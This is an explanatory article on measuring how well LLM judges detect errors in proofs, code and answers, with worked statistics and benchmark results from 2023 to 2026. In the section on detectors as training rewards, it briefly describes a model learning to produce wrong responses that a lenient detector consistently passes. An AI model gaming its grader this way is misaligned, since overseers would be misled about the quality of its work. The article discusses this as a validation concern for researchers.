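# Validating error detectors when human-labelled benchmarks are scarce

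## What is an error detector, and what does it take to validate one?

An error detector is a program that decides whether an answer contains an error. The answer, or *response*, may be a mathematical proof, a piece of code, a summary or a chatbot's reply. Many detectors also give a reason for their decision. Some are simple rules that compare a final number with an answer key. Most new ones are language models prompted or trained to assess text, usually called *judges*. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for human evaluation, which they regarded as the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly".

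Validating a detector means finding out how often it is wrong, and in which direction. The direct way is to have qualified people label a set of responses, run the detector on the same set, and compare the results. The human label is called the *reference label*, though it can also be wrong, and the responses with both a human label and a detector's decision form the *labelled sample*. This method is awkward because labelling requires the careful reading that people build detectors to avoid.

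### Verdict, place and justification

Suppose a tank holds 240 litres. A pump removes three eighths of the water in the first hour and another 40 litres in the second. How much is left? A worked solution runs:

1. Three eighths of 240 is 90.
2. 240 − 90 = 150.
3. 150 − 40 = 120.
4. So 120 litres are left.

A good detector outputs something like "error in step 3: 150 minus 40 is 110". That output contains a *verdict* (there is an error), a *place* (step 3) and a *justification* (the subtraction is wrong). The verdict can be right even when the place or the justification is wrong. "Error in step 1: three eighths of 240 is 80" has the right verdict but the wrong place. "Error in step 3: the pump removes 40 per cent of the remaining water" has the right verdict and place, but its justification comes from a misreading of the problem. Scoring verdicts alone would count all three outputs as successes.

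*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separately scored whether a model could detect a faulty solution, find its first wrong step and explain the error, using about 3,000 solutions to grade-school problems. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, flagged 92% of the faulty solutions. It named the first wrong step in only 49% of them, and in 46% it named the step and also gave an acceptable reason. Most of the drop came from failing to locate the error; once the model had found the step, its reason was usually sound. Later models narrowed the gap between detecting and locating errors but did not close it. On the olympiad-level proofs in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 scored 89.7 out of 100 on judging whether a response was correct and 70.6 on finding the first error. Both scores average its accuracy on faulty and sound responses.

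### Measuring verdicts

Verdicts are the easiest part to count. If 100 of 1,000 responses contain an error, the *error rate* is 10%. A detector might flag 70 of the 100 faulty responses and miss the other 30. It might pass 810 of the 900 sound responses and wrongly flag the other 90.

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of faulty responses that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound responses that it passes. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are faulty. The detector flags 160 responses, of which 70 are faulty, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. This happens even though it passes nine in ten sound responses, because there are many more sound responses than faulty ones.

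| Measure | The detector | A detector that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70 / 100 = 0.70 | 0 |
| Specificity | 810 / 900 = 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 70 / 160 = 0.44 | undefined |
| Raw agreement with the labels | 880 / 1,000 = 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0 |

Many papers treat a correct response as the positive case. In those papers, "sensitivity" means the specificity defined above, and a "false positive" is a missed error.

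*Raw agreement*, or accuracy, is the share of responses on which the detector and the label agree. In the example, the detector's raw agreement is 88%, lower than the 90% for a program that never flags anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a statistical comparison of agreement measures, gives the formula as (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The detector flags 16% of responses and the labels mark 10% as faulty, so two raters who flagged at those rates at random would agree on 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90, or 77.2%, of responses. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), about 0.47. For the program that never flags anything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

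Whether a judge passes its test can depend on whether agreement is measured as raw agreement or kappa. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written humanitarian situation reports, the project plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name a statistic. Four judges were compared with one author's blind labels on about 100 items. All four passed on raw agreement, with scores between 0.79 and 0.91, but only one passed on kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Zheng and colleagues' headline figure, that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, is less exposed to this problem because their raters chose the better of two answers, and neither outcome dominates in that task. If one response in ten were faulty, a detector with 80% agreement would score ten points lower than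 one that never flagged anything.

Kappa has a defect of its own, which is that it moves with the error rate. *Youden's J*, equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, does not. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the verdict carries no information and 1 that it is perfect. The next table keeps the detector's sensitivity at 0.7 and its specificity at 0.9, and changes only the material:

| Error rate | Flags per 1,000 | Precision | Raw agreement | Kappa | J |
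|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 106 | 7% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 160 | 44% | 88% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 400 | 88% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

From the bottom row to the top, raw agreement improves while nearly everything a user would care about gets worse. Error rates do change like this in practice. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger charts counterexamples found in preprints. Papers with a central claim that needed reworking made up 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, and 1.46% of 137 from August and September. The second figure is only two papers, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and if that removes errors, later detectors will check papers with fewer errors and a larger share of their alarms will be false.

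*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds for J, or for balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and ranks detectors identically. It rejects kappa outright, because kappa measures whether two raters are consistent, and correcting for chance has no purpose when the truth is known. In one of the paper's examples, two judges assessed 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49). A judge that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 0.92, higher than either. A is better for comparing how often two models misbehave, which is the paper's intended use, but a team that has to follow up every flag by hand might reasonably prefer B.

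J stays fixed in the table because sensitivity and specificity do, but both may change on real material. For example, if a detector catches arithmetic slips but misses subtle gaps in proofs, its sensitivity will be lower on a new batch of responses with more gaps and fewer slips. No formula can correct for this without labels from the new batch.

### Why labels are scarce

Certifying that a response is sound takes a long time because the reader has to check everything. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work to label 200 solutions, about two and a half hours each, and most of their annotators had advanced graduate training. For *MathDebugger* (2025), a study of errors in synthetic mathematical data, 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers worked for two months at a cost of about $50,000. Material closer to everyday use takes less time. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting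 Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), 14 annotators spent 90 hours on 900 responses. The work is also unrewarding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn writes that AI solutions are often cryptic and full of needless calculation, that going through one can be "exceptionally unpleasant and time-consuming", and that mathematicians get less credit for this work than for the discovery itself.

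Money does not fully solve this, because there may be few people qualified to label hard material. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 evaluators for the university-level proofs in *QEDBENCH* and matched each to problems within their own field of publication. They wanted two independent readers for every problem and a third when those two disagreed, which increases the demand on the same small group. *ProcessBench* (2024), an earlier collection of solutions in which experts marked the first error, began with three annotators per solution.

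Meanwhile, the supply of responses grows with no such limit. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and therefore a construction that the other two used.

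Labelled benchmarks also become less informative over time. Gonzalez and colleagues took their proofs from the newest models available when grading began, but GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out afterwards. The labels remain correct, but newer models make different mistakes, so a detector's results on the old proofs become weaker evidence of how well it works now. A benchmark can become too easy as well. The detector Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on *ProcessBench*, a leading result, but 37.3 on the same task with the harder proofs in *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker detectors marked nearly every step of those proofs as correct.

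### Three uses, three kinds of evidence

How many labels a detector needs, and of what kind, depends on what it is for.

One use is to reject single responses, so that a user never sees them or an expert never has to read them. Here each mistake has its own victim. At an error rate of 10%, the detector in the example throws away 90 sound responses to stop 70 faulty ones, and whether that is a good bargain depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In research the proportions are often reversed and nearly everything is faulty. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, point out that a detector can then reach high accuracy by rejecting every candidate, including the discovery. They propose to cap the share of sound solutions that the detector rejects, and to make sensitivity as high as possible under that cap. They also derive what the expert pays.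 With error rate *e*, the number of passed responses that an expert must read for each sound one is

1 + *e* (1 − sensitivity) / ((1 − *e*) × specificity).

If one candidate in a hundred is sound, an expert without a detector reads 100 on average to find one. A detector with sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9 reduces that to 34, and raising the sensitivity to 0.9 reduces it to 12. In both cases, the detector wrongly rejects one sound solution in ten. A detector used this way has to be validated on the material it will filter, at the threshold its operators will set. The sound responses in the sample matter as much as the faulty ones, but when only one in a hundred is sound, a random sample of 200 will contain about two. If the aim is also to repair responses, which Kamoi and colleagues give as the other purpose of error detection, somebody has to check where the detector locates the error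 and how it justifies its verdict, as well as the verdict itself.

Estimating an error rate over many responses is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require knowing which verdicts are wrong. But the share of responses flagged can differ from the error rate, as in the example, where the detector flags 16% when the true rate is 10%. Collot and colleagues show that using the flagged share also shrinks differences between models, multiplying them by J. If a second model has an error rate of 20%, the same detector flags 22% of its responses, so a true gap of ten points looks like six. The flagged share can also match the error rate when many verdicts are wrong. In the example, a detector with sensitivity 0.55 and specificity 0.95 would flag exactly 10% because its 45 misses and 45 false alarms cancel out, but it would still be wrong about 90 responses.

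This second use requires good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, with their uncertainty stated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a smaller set that both people and the judge have assessed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing sensitivity and specificity along with J and confidence intervals, and warns against carrying these estimates over from one model to another without justification. A judge that is more lenient towards one model's style can make one of two equally good models look better.

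The last use is as a training signal. In reinforcement learning a model writes several responses to a problem, the detector's verdicts become rewards, and training makes the rewarded kinds of response more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the verdicts are unreliable. In the simplest version of their analysis the share *p* of wrong responses changes over time as

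d*p*/d*t* = −η (J / σ) *p*² (1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction. Above zero, wrong responses die out and a noisier detector only makes this slower. At zero the model drifts, and below zero training makes it worse. Experiments in which Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python reproduced the turning point at zero. By this reckoning the detector in the example, with a J of 0.6, would be quite good enough to train on.

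That conclusion assumes that the detector's mistakes fall at random among the wrong responses and among the sound ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the mistakes matters more than their rate. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down. A type of wrong response that the detector consistently passes is more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce it, and progress may then stall or collapse even if such responses were rare at first. The detector's mistakes also shift as the model improves. A sample labelled before training can easily contain no example of the response that later does the damage, so people who use a detector in training need to keep labelling responses as training goes on, especially those the detector passes.

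## How well do detectors do where experts have labelled real errors?

Detectors do much better than they did in 2024, but they still miss many errors in difficult work, and how many they miss depends heavily on which responses the experts labelled. Suitable responses are hard to find. When Kamoi and colleagues built ReaLMistake, an early collection of labelled responses, they ruled out most of the obvious tasks. Readers disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important, so nobody can say whether a detector judged this correctly. Sorting words has clear answers, but people don't use language models for anything like it. Strong models had stopped making mistakes in grade-school mathematics, and specialist questions would have been too hard for the annotators.

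### ReaLMistake and the detectors of 2024

Kamoi and colleagues designed three tasks to get around this. In the first, a model writes a mathematical word problem and its solution, meeting two to four requirements, such as using only whole numbers. In the second, it checks every piece of information in a claim against passages of evidence. In the third, it answers a factual question or explains why the question has no answer, and many of the questions contain a small false detail. Annotators can check the responses against fixed criteria: valid reasoning, adherence to the instructions, faithfulness to the supplied text and factual accuracy. The tasks require only school mathematics and Wikipedia, yet GPT-4 made an error in about 62% of its responses and Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, in about 80%.

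Annotators took about six minutes per response, and a second annotator verified every label. They discarded only 3.8% of the material as subjective or affected by some other kind of error. Experts who tried the detection task themselves on 210 of the responses reached an average F1 of 95.7 out of 100. *F1* combines precision and sensitivity into one figure that is low if either is low.

Language models did far worse. The table shows results for the fact-checking task on GPT-4's responses, 62.9% of which were faulty. The last column contains approximate values calculated from the other columns.

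| Detector | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 11.9% | 95.0% | 20.8 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38.6% | 78.2% | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.2% | 62.4% | 69.9 | −0.02 |
| Random guessing | 62.9% | 62.9% | 62.9 | 0 |
| Human experts | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5 | 0.88 |

Most of GPT-4's and Claude's flags were correct, but both models missed most of the errors. On the other two tasks, GPT-4 caught 60% of the faulty word problems and 13% of the faulty answers to questions, while Claude caught 36% and 26%. GPT-4 did much better on Llama 2's mistakes, catching 55% to 87% of them.

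Only two of the 12 detectors beat random guessing on this task by F1, and both were versions of Llama 2. The two versions of GPT-4 came last. This ranking mostly reflects how F1 works. F1 ignores the correct responses that a detector passes, so when most responses contain errors, it rewards flagging nearly everything. A program that flagged every response would have scored 77. Of the responses Llama 2 flagged, 62% contained errors, the same as the rate across all responses, so its verdicts carried no information. GPT-4's verdicts carried some information, but far too little to be useful for catching errors.

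Kamoi and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the definition of an error the same. Asking a model to detect errors, instead of asking whether the response was valid, raised sensitivity by 17% on average. Listing "error" before "no error" among the options raised it by an average of 16% or 27%, depending on the wording. The effects varied widely between models and were small for the strongest ones. Three common ways of improving a model's answers did not help: taking the majority of five attempts, polling several models, and supplying written steps for the evaluation.

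Newer models are still sensitive to their prompts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two frontier ones on human-graded competition proofs, and every model's accuracy changed with the prompt. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier models but up to 25% less consistent. With a set of specialised prompts, one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-35B, performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A validation result therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt that was tested, and a team that rewrites the prompt needs to test again.

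### Where errors are rare

For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write comments on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, to help the students fix them. A comment counts as faulty if it gives wrong advice or refers to code that isn't there. Experts labelled the comments of six models and found about 7.5% faulty, whereas most responses in ReaLMistake were faulty. Labelling the comments of just five of the models took about 200 hours. Fourteen models then judged the comments.

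Most judges had a specificity (the paper's "true positive rate") above 96% and a sensitivity (its "true negative rate") below 25%. A judge with exactly 96% specificity and 25% sensitivity would have a J of 0.21, and two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. It would agree with the experts on 91% of the comments, while a program that never flags anything would agree on 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the faulty comments, more than any other judge, but had the lowest specificity, at 83.8%.

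Combining the judges helped a little. When a comment was flagged if fewer than eight of the 14 judges approved it, sensitivity was 19.2%. Flagging a comment if at least four judges objected raised sensitivity to 30.9%, with a specificity of 95.5%. More than a quarter of the faulty comments got past all 14 judges, which limits how much voting can help.

Jain and colleagues got further by giving up on single verdicts and estimating each model's error rate. For a writing model with error rate *e*, the share of comments that a given judge flags should be

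*e* × sensitivity + (1 − *e*) × (1 − specificity).

With 14 models judging one another's comments, there are 196 such shares and 42 unknowns: 14 error rates, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities. The method searches for the values that best reproduce the observed shares. The shares alone don't determine these values, because each predicted share equals the judge's false-alarm rate plus *e* × J, so doubling every error rate and halving every J would fit equally well. Without human labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. Jain and colleagues therefore penalised departures from the values that experts had established for some of the models. With one model's comments labelled, the method matched the best voting scheme, and with five labelled, its error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points.

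That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the six models' error rates are so close together that guessing each one as the average of the other five, without any judges, would be off by 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a judge is equally good at catching every model's mistakes. But Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught Claude's mistakes more easily than Gemini's in their olympiad-level proofs.

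### Lenient in one subject, severe in another

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the idea that language models are lenient judges by nature. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the flaws in each. The paper treats sound responses as positive, so the figures below are converted to treat flawed responses as positive.

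| Detector | Medicine: sensitivity | Medicine: specificity | Science: sensitivity | Science: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8% | 95.2% | 92.1% | 58.1% |
| o3-mini | 78.1% | 100% | 95.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2% | 93.5% | 95.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 98.4% | 74.9% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.8% | 100% | 68.1% | 54.2% |

All five models accepted too many flawed answers in medicine and rejected too many sound ones in science. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed nearly half the flawed medical answers and rejected more than 60% of the sound scientific ones. A team that had validated it only on the medical dataset would have badly mispredicted its behaviour on the scientific one.

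The two datasets differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. The medical flaws are mistakes GPT-4 made on licensing-exam questions, most of which were chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong. The scientific flaws were planted. GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions to graduate-level questions, and experts with relevant training revised most of the solutions to make the errors harder to spot. The mathematical and programming datasets also rely on planted errors, which may not resemble the errors models make without being asked to.

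The experts had trouble with the medical questions too. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and on 97 of the 319, neither of the two assigned clinicians reached the published answer. Recchia and colleagues excluded those 97. On the rest, another clinician caught only 44% of the flawed answers, fewer than most of the models did.

Newer models have closed some of the gaps. In 2025, the best model at judging sentences about Lojban grammar had an F1 of 0.77 (counting sound sentences as positive), well below the human expert. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, o3 reached 0.90, close to the expert's 0.92.

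### Judging answers to questions one cannot answer

A judge that compares a response with its own answer would make both kinds of error, accepting mistakes it would have made itself and rejecting correct solutions to problems it got wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how far judging depends on being able to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses, with instructions to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong.

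The judges agreed well with the experts on questions that the judges had answered correctly themselves, and poorly on the others. GPT-4o's kappa for choosing the correct response from a pair fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it had to rely on its own answers to questions that it could not solve. Giving the judges a correct answer written by a person restored most of the lost agreement. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with such an answer than GPT-4o could without one.

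A wrong reference answer is worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a human-written reference answer, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. This matters because models often write the reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

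When labels are scarce, easy questions are the cheapest to label, but the judge can answer those correctly and will look reliable on them. Labels on the questions it gets wrong would reveal its weakness, and those questions also tend to take experts longest. If the budget allows only one kind of human work, writing correct answers for the judge to use may be worth more than grading extra responses, at least where a question has a definite answer.

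Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, found a similar link without using expert graders. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They labelled the responses using answer keys and test programs. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so a judge could not rely on differences in style. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, and got no credit if its two verdicts conflicted. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so scores below 50% can come from inconsistency as well as bad judgement.

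GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, each within about two points of the model's own accuracy at solving the same problems. The two accuracies differed more within individual subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75% of the pairs correctly but solved 59% of the problems, while in programming Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged 64% of the pairs correctly. Models trained to reason at length before answering were much better judges, with o3-mini reaching 80.9% at its highest setting.

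### Scores in 2026

Reasoning models also did much better on harder material. On whole proofs in Hard2Verify, GPT-5 averaged 89.7%, while GPT-4.1, released a few months earlier, averaged 58.9%, little better than guessing. The open model gpt-oss-120B improved with more reasoning too, and its score for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over many brief attempts made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues also tested two ways of finding the first error in a proof. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when they labelled every step, and the first one marked wrong was taken as the answer, than when they had to name the first error directly. Gemini's average rose from 52.5% to 66.1%.

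The most recent scores come from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026). Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled 888 proofs that models had written for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. They read each proof to the end because a model's first mistake is often harmless and the fatal gap comes later. The table converts the results for six of the 11 models. In the second column, a detection counts only if the detector's reason also agrees well enough with the experts' analysis.

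| Detector | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with an acceptable reason | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% | 0.52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 82.5% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 66.9% | 0.32 |

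The best detector accepted more than a quarter of the faulty proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of them. The tests used models available in July 2026, and later ones may do better. Kong and colleagues also trained a smaller open model on about 2,000 expert labels and ran it eight times on each proof, rejecting the proof if any run found a fault. On 94 proofs held out from training, it caught 85.0% of the faulty ones and accepted 79.4% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.5 caught 80.0% and accepted 63.2%.

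On 31 problems that all 11 models had both attempted and judged, the models that wrote better proofs caught more errors (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to pass fewer sound proofs (−0.49, which with 11 models could be chance). In the full set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as by treating a conventional omission as a gap. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception among the strong provers. It wrote the second-best undergraduate proofs of any model tested but was one of the most lenient judges, so inability to do the mathematics cannot fully explain leniency.

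GPT-5.5 averages 76% here, while the older GPT-5 averaged 90% on Hard2Verify, probably because Kong and colleagues selected proofs that are hard to judge. They ran a smaller model on each proof several times and discarded the proofs on which its verdicts were consistent. The two collections also define an error differently. In Hard2Verify, one faulty step makes the whole proof faulty, and every step that depends on it also counts as wrong. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, so a proof that fails under the first rule could pass under the second. Scores can show progress when two models check the same responses, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did, but score differences across collections mostly reflect how the collections were built.

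### What limits these benchmarks

The way examples were selected biases the scores in both directions. Several collections leave out material that experts could not agree on. Krumdick and colleagues dropped 14% of their responses for this reason, and Recchia and colleagues dropped every legal, surgical and Lojban sentence on which reviewers were split. Detectors will probably do worse in ordinary use, where such cases are not removed, than the published scores suggest. Choosing questions because a particular model failed on them, as in JudgeBench and the medical data, makes detectors look worse than they would on everyday material. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out. The collections' error rates are also artificial, so the precision measured on them does not carry over to everyday material.

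The errors also come from models that people have mostly stopped using. ReaLMistake contains mistakes made by GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the medical answers in FindTheFlaws are GPT-4's. Research on new detectors still relies on such collections. For example, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests its method partly on Hard2Verify, whose proofs come from three models of 2025. A detector's score can depend heavily on which model made the mistakes. Tan and colleagues built one set of pairs from GPT-4o's responses and a second from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on the first set and 44.8% on the second.

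The last limitation is small sample size, which is worst for the hardest material. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses 21 research-level proofs, so a single verdict changes the measured accuracy by almost five percentage points. Larger collections have the same problem once they are split into subsets. Hard2Verify has 200 proofs, of which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72, and only four of those 72 were entirely correct. Wrongly rejecting one of those four would lower a detector's measured specificity on Claude's proofs from 100% to 75%.

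## How precisely can a small labelled sample measure a detector?

A sample needs enough sound responses as well as enough faulty ones. Four sound proofs, for example, are too few to measure specificity. If experts label 100 random responses and find errors in 10, only those 10 help estimate sensitivity, the share of errors that the detector catches. The other 90 help estimate its false alarm rate, so the same sample can be large enough to measure specificity but far too small to measure sensitivity.

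### Intervals for sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the detector catches 7 of the 10 errors. Its measured sensitivity is 70%, but a detector that catches only half of all errors in the long run would also catch at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For shares based on small counts, a good choice is the *Wilson interval*:

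(*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4),

where *n* is the number of errors in the sample, *x* the number that the detector caught, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 of 10, it runs from about 40% to 89%. For 35 of 50, where the measured sensitivity is also 70%, it runs from about 56% to 81%. The formula works for specificity too, with sound responses in place of errors. If the detector passed 81 of the other 90 responses, its specificity is probably between 82% and 95%.

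Many papers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured share. This approximation works badly here because its width depends on the measured share, so a lucky sample looks precise. A detector that catches 9 of 10 errors gets an interval from 71% to an impossible 109%, and one that catches all 10 gets an interval of zero width. If the true sensitivity is 70%, 15% of samples give one of these two results, and both intervals exclude the true value. Over all samples of ten errors at that sensitivity, this supposed 95% interval contains the true value only 84% of the time, compared with 92% for Wilson's interval. Wilson's interval includes every sensitivity that is reasonably compatible with the result, based on the spread expected at that sensitivity. For 10 out of 10, it runs from 72% to 100%.

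Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several intervals by simulation. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true share, the normal-approximation interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes less than 60%. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the labelled responses many times and takes the middle 95% of the results, was also unreliable. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. For F1, which has no simple interval formula like Wilson's, Anglin recommends a modified bootstrap that adds one imaginary response to each of the four combinations of label and verdict before resampling.

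Anglin also calculated how many cases are needed for a given precision. The table converts these figures for 95% intervals (by the Agresti–Coull method, a simplified version of Wilson's) into the random sample sizes needed when one response in ten is faulty.

| Expected sensitivity | Errors needed for ±10 points | Random responses to label | Errors needed for ±5 points | Random responses to label |
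|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 780 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 80% | 61 | 610 | 245 | 2,450 |
| 90% | 40 | 400 | 145 | 1,450 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many labels. Pandit and colleagues needed two and a half hours per proof, and at that rate even 780 proofs would take almost 2,000 hours.

These figures assume that the responses are independent. Benchmarks often contain several answers to the same problem, and a detector that interprets the problem incorrectly may misjudge all of them. With *B* faulty responses per problem and a correlation ρ between the detector's results on the same problem, *n* errors are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + ρ(*B* − 1)) independent ones. For example, fifty errors, five from each of ten problems, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 17 independent errors. Anglin found that intervals that ignore this clustering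 are too narrow, and that the correction should also account for the number of clusters when there are few of them.

### Why labelling only flagged responses hides the misses

A sample made up only of flagged responses measures a detector's precision, but not how many errors it missed. In the 1,000-response example, experts who read all 160 flagged responses would find 70 faulty and 90 sound, whether the detector had missed 30 errors or 300. Evaluators with few labels may still want to use them all on flagged responses, because most of the errors are there and somebody may have to read those responses anyway.

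Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, illustrate it with a heart scan that 2,688 patients had for suspected coronary artery disease. Only 471 also had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Doctors mainly referred patients whose scan was positive, so 427 of the 1,423 with a positive scan had the test, but only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Among the 471, the scan had caught 195 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 97.5%. But 5 of the 44 tested patients with a negative scan had the disease. If the same share holds for all 1,265, the scan missed about 144 cases. The corrected sensitivity is 81.9%, with an interval from 68% to 93%, and the corrected specificity is 59.2% instead of 14.4%.

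The correction, which Begg and Greenes devised for medical tests, works equally well for error detectors. It requires separate random samples of flagged and passed responses. Let *f* be the share of all responses that the detector flags, *a* the share of labelled flagged responses that are faulty, and *b* the share of labelled passed responses that are faulty. Then

sensitivity = *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*),

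specificity = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose the detector flags 16% of responses, and experts label 50 flagged and 50 passed ones. They find 22 errors among the flagged responses and 2 among the passed. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 22/24, or 92%, but each passed response in the sample represents about five times as many responses as each flagged one. After reweighting, caught errors make up an estimated 0.16 × 0.44 = 0.0704 of all responses and missed errors 0.84 × 0.04 = 0.0336, so the sensitivity is 0.0704 / 0.104, or about 68%.

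The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the two errors found among the 50 passed responses. With one error instead of two, the estimate would be 81%, and with four it would be 51%. The specificity would be about 90% in every case. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 50 runs from about 1% to 13%, and that range alone allows a sensitivity between 38% and 88%. By the variance formula that Arifin and Yusof give, the passed group contributes about 94% of the uncertainty, so labelling more flagged responses would hardly reduce it.

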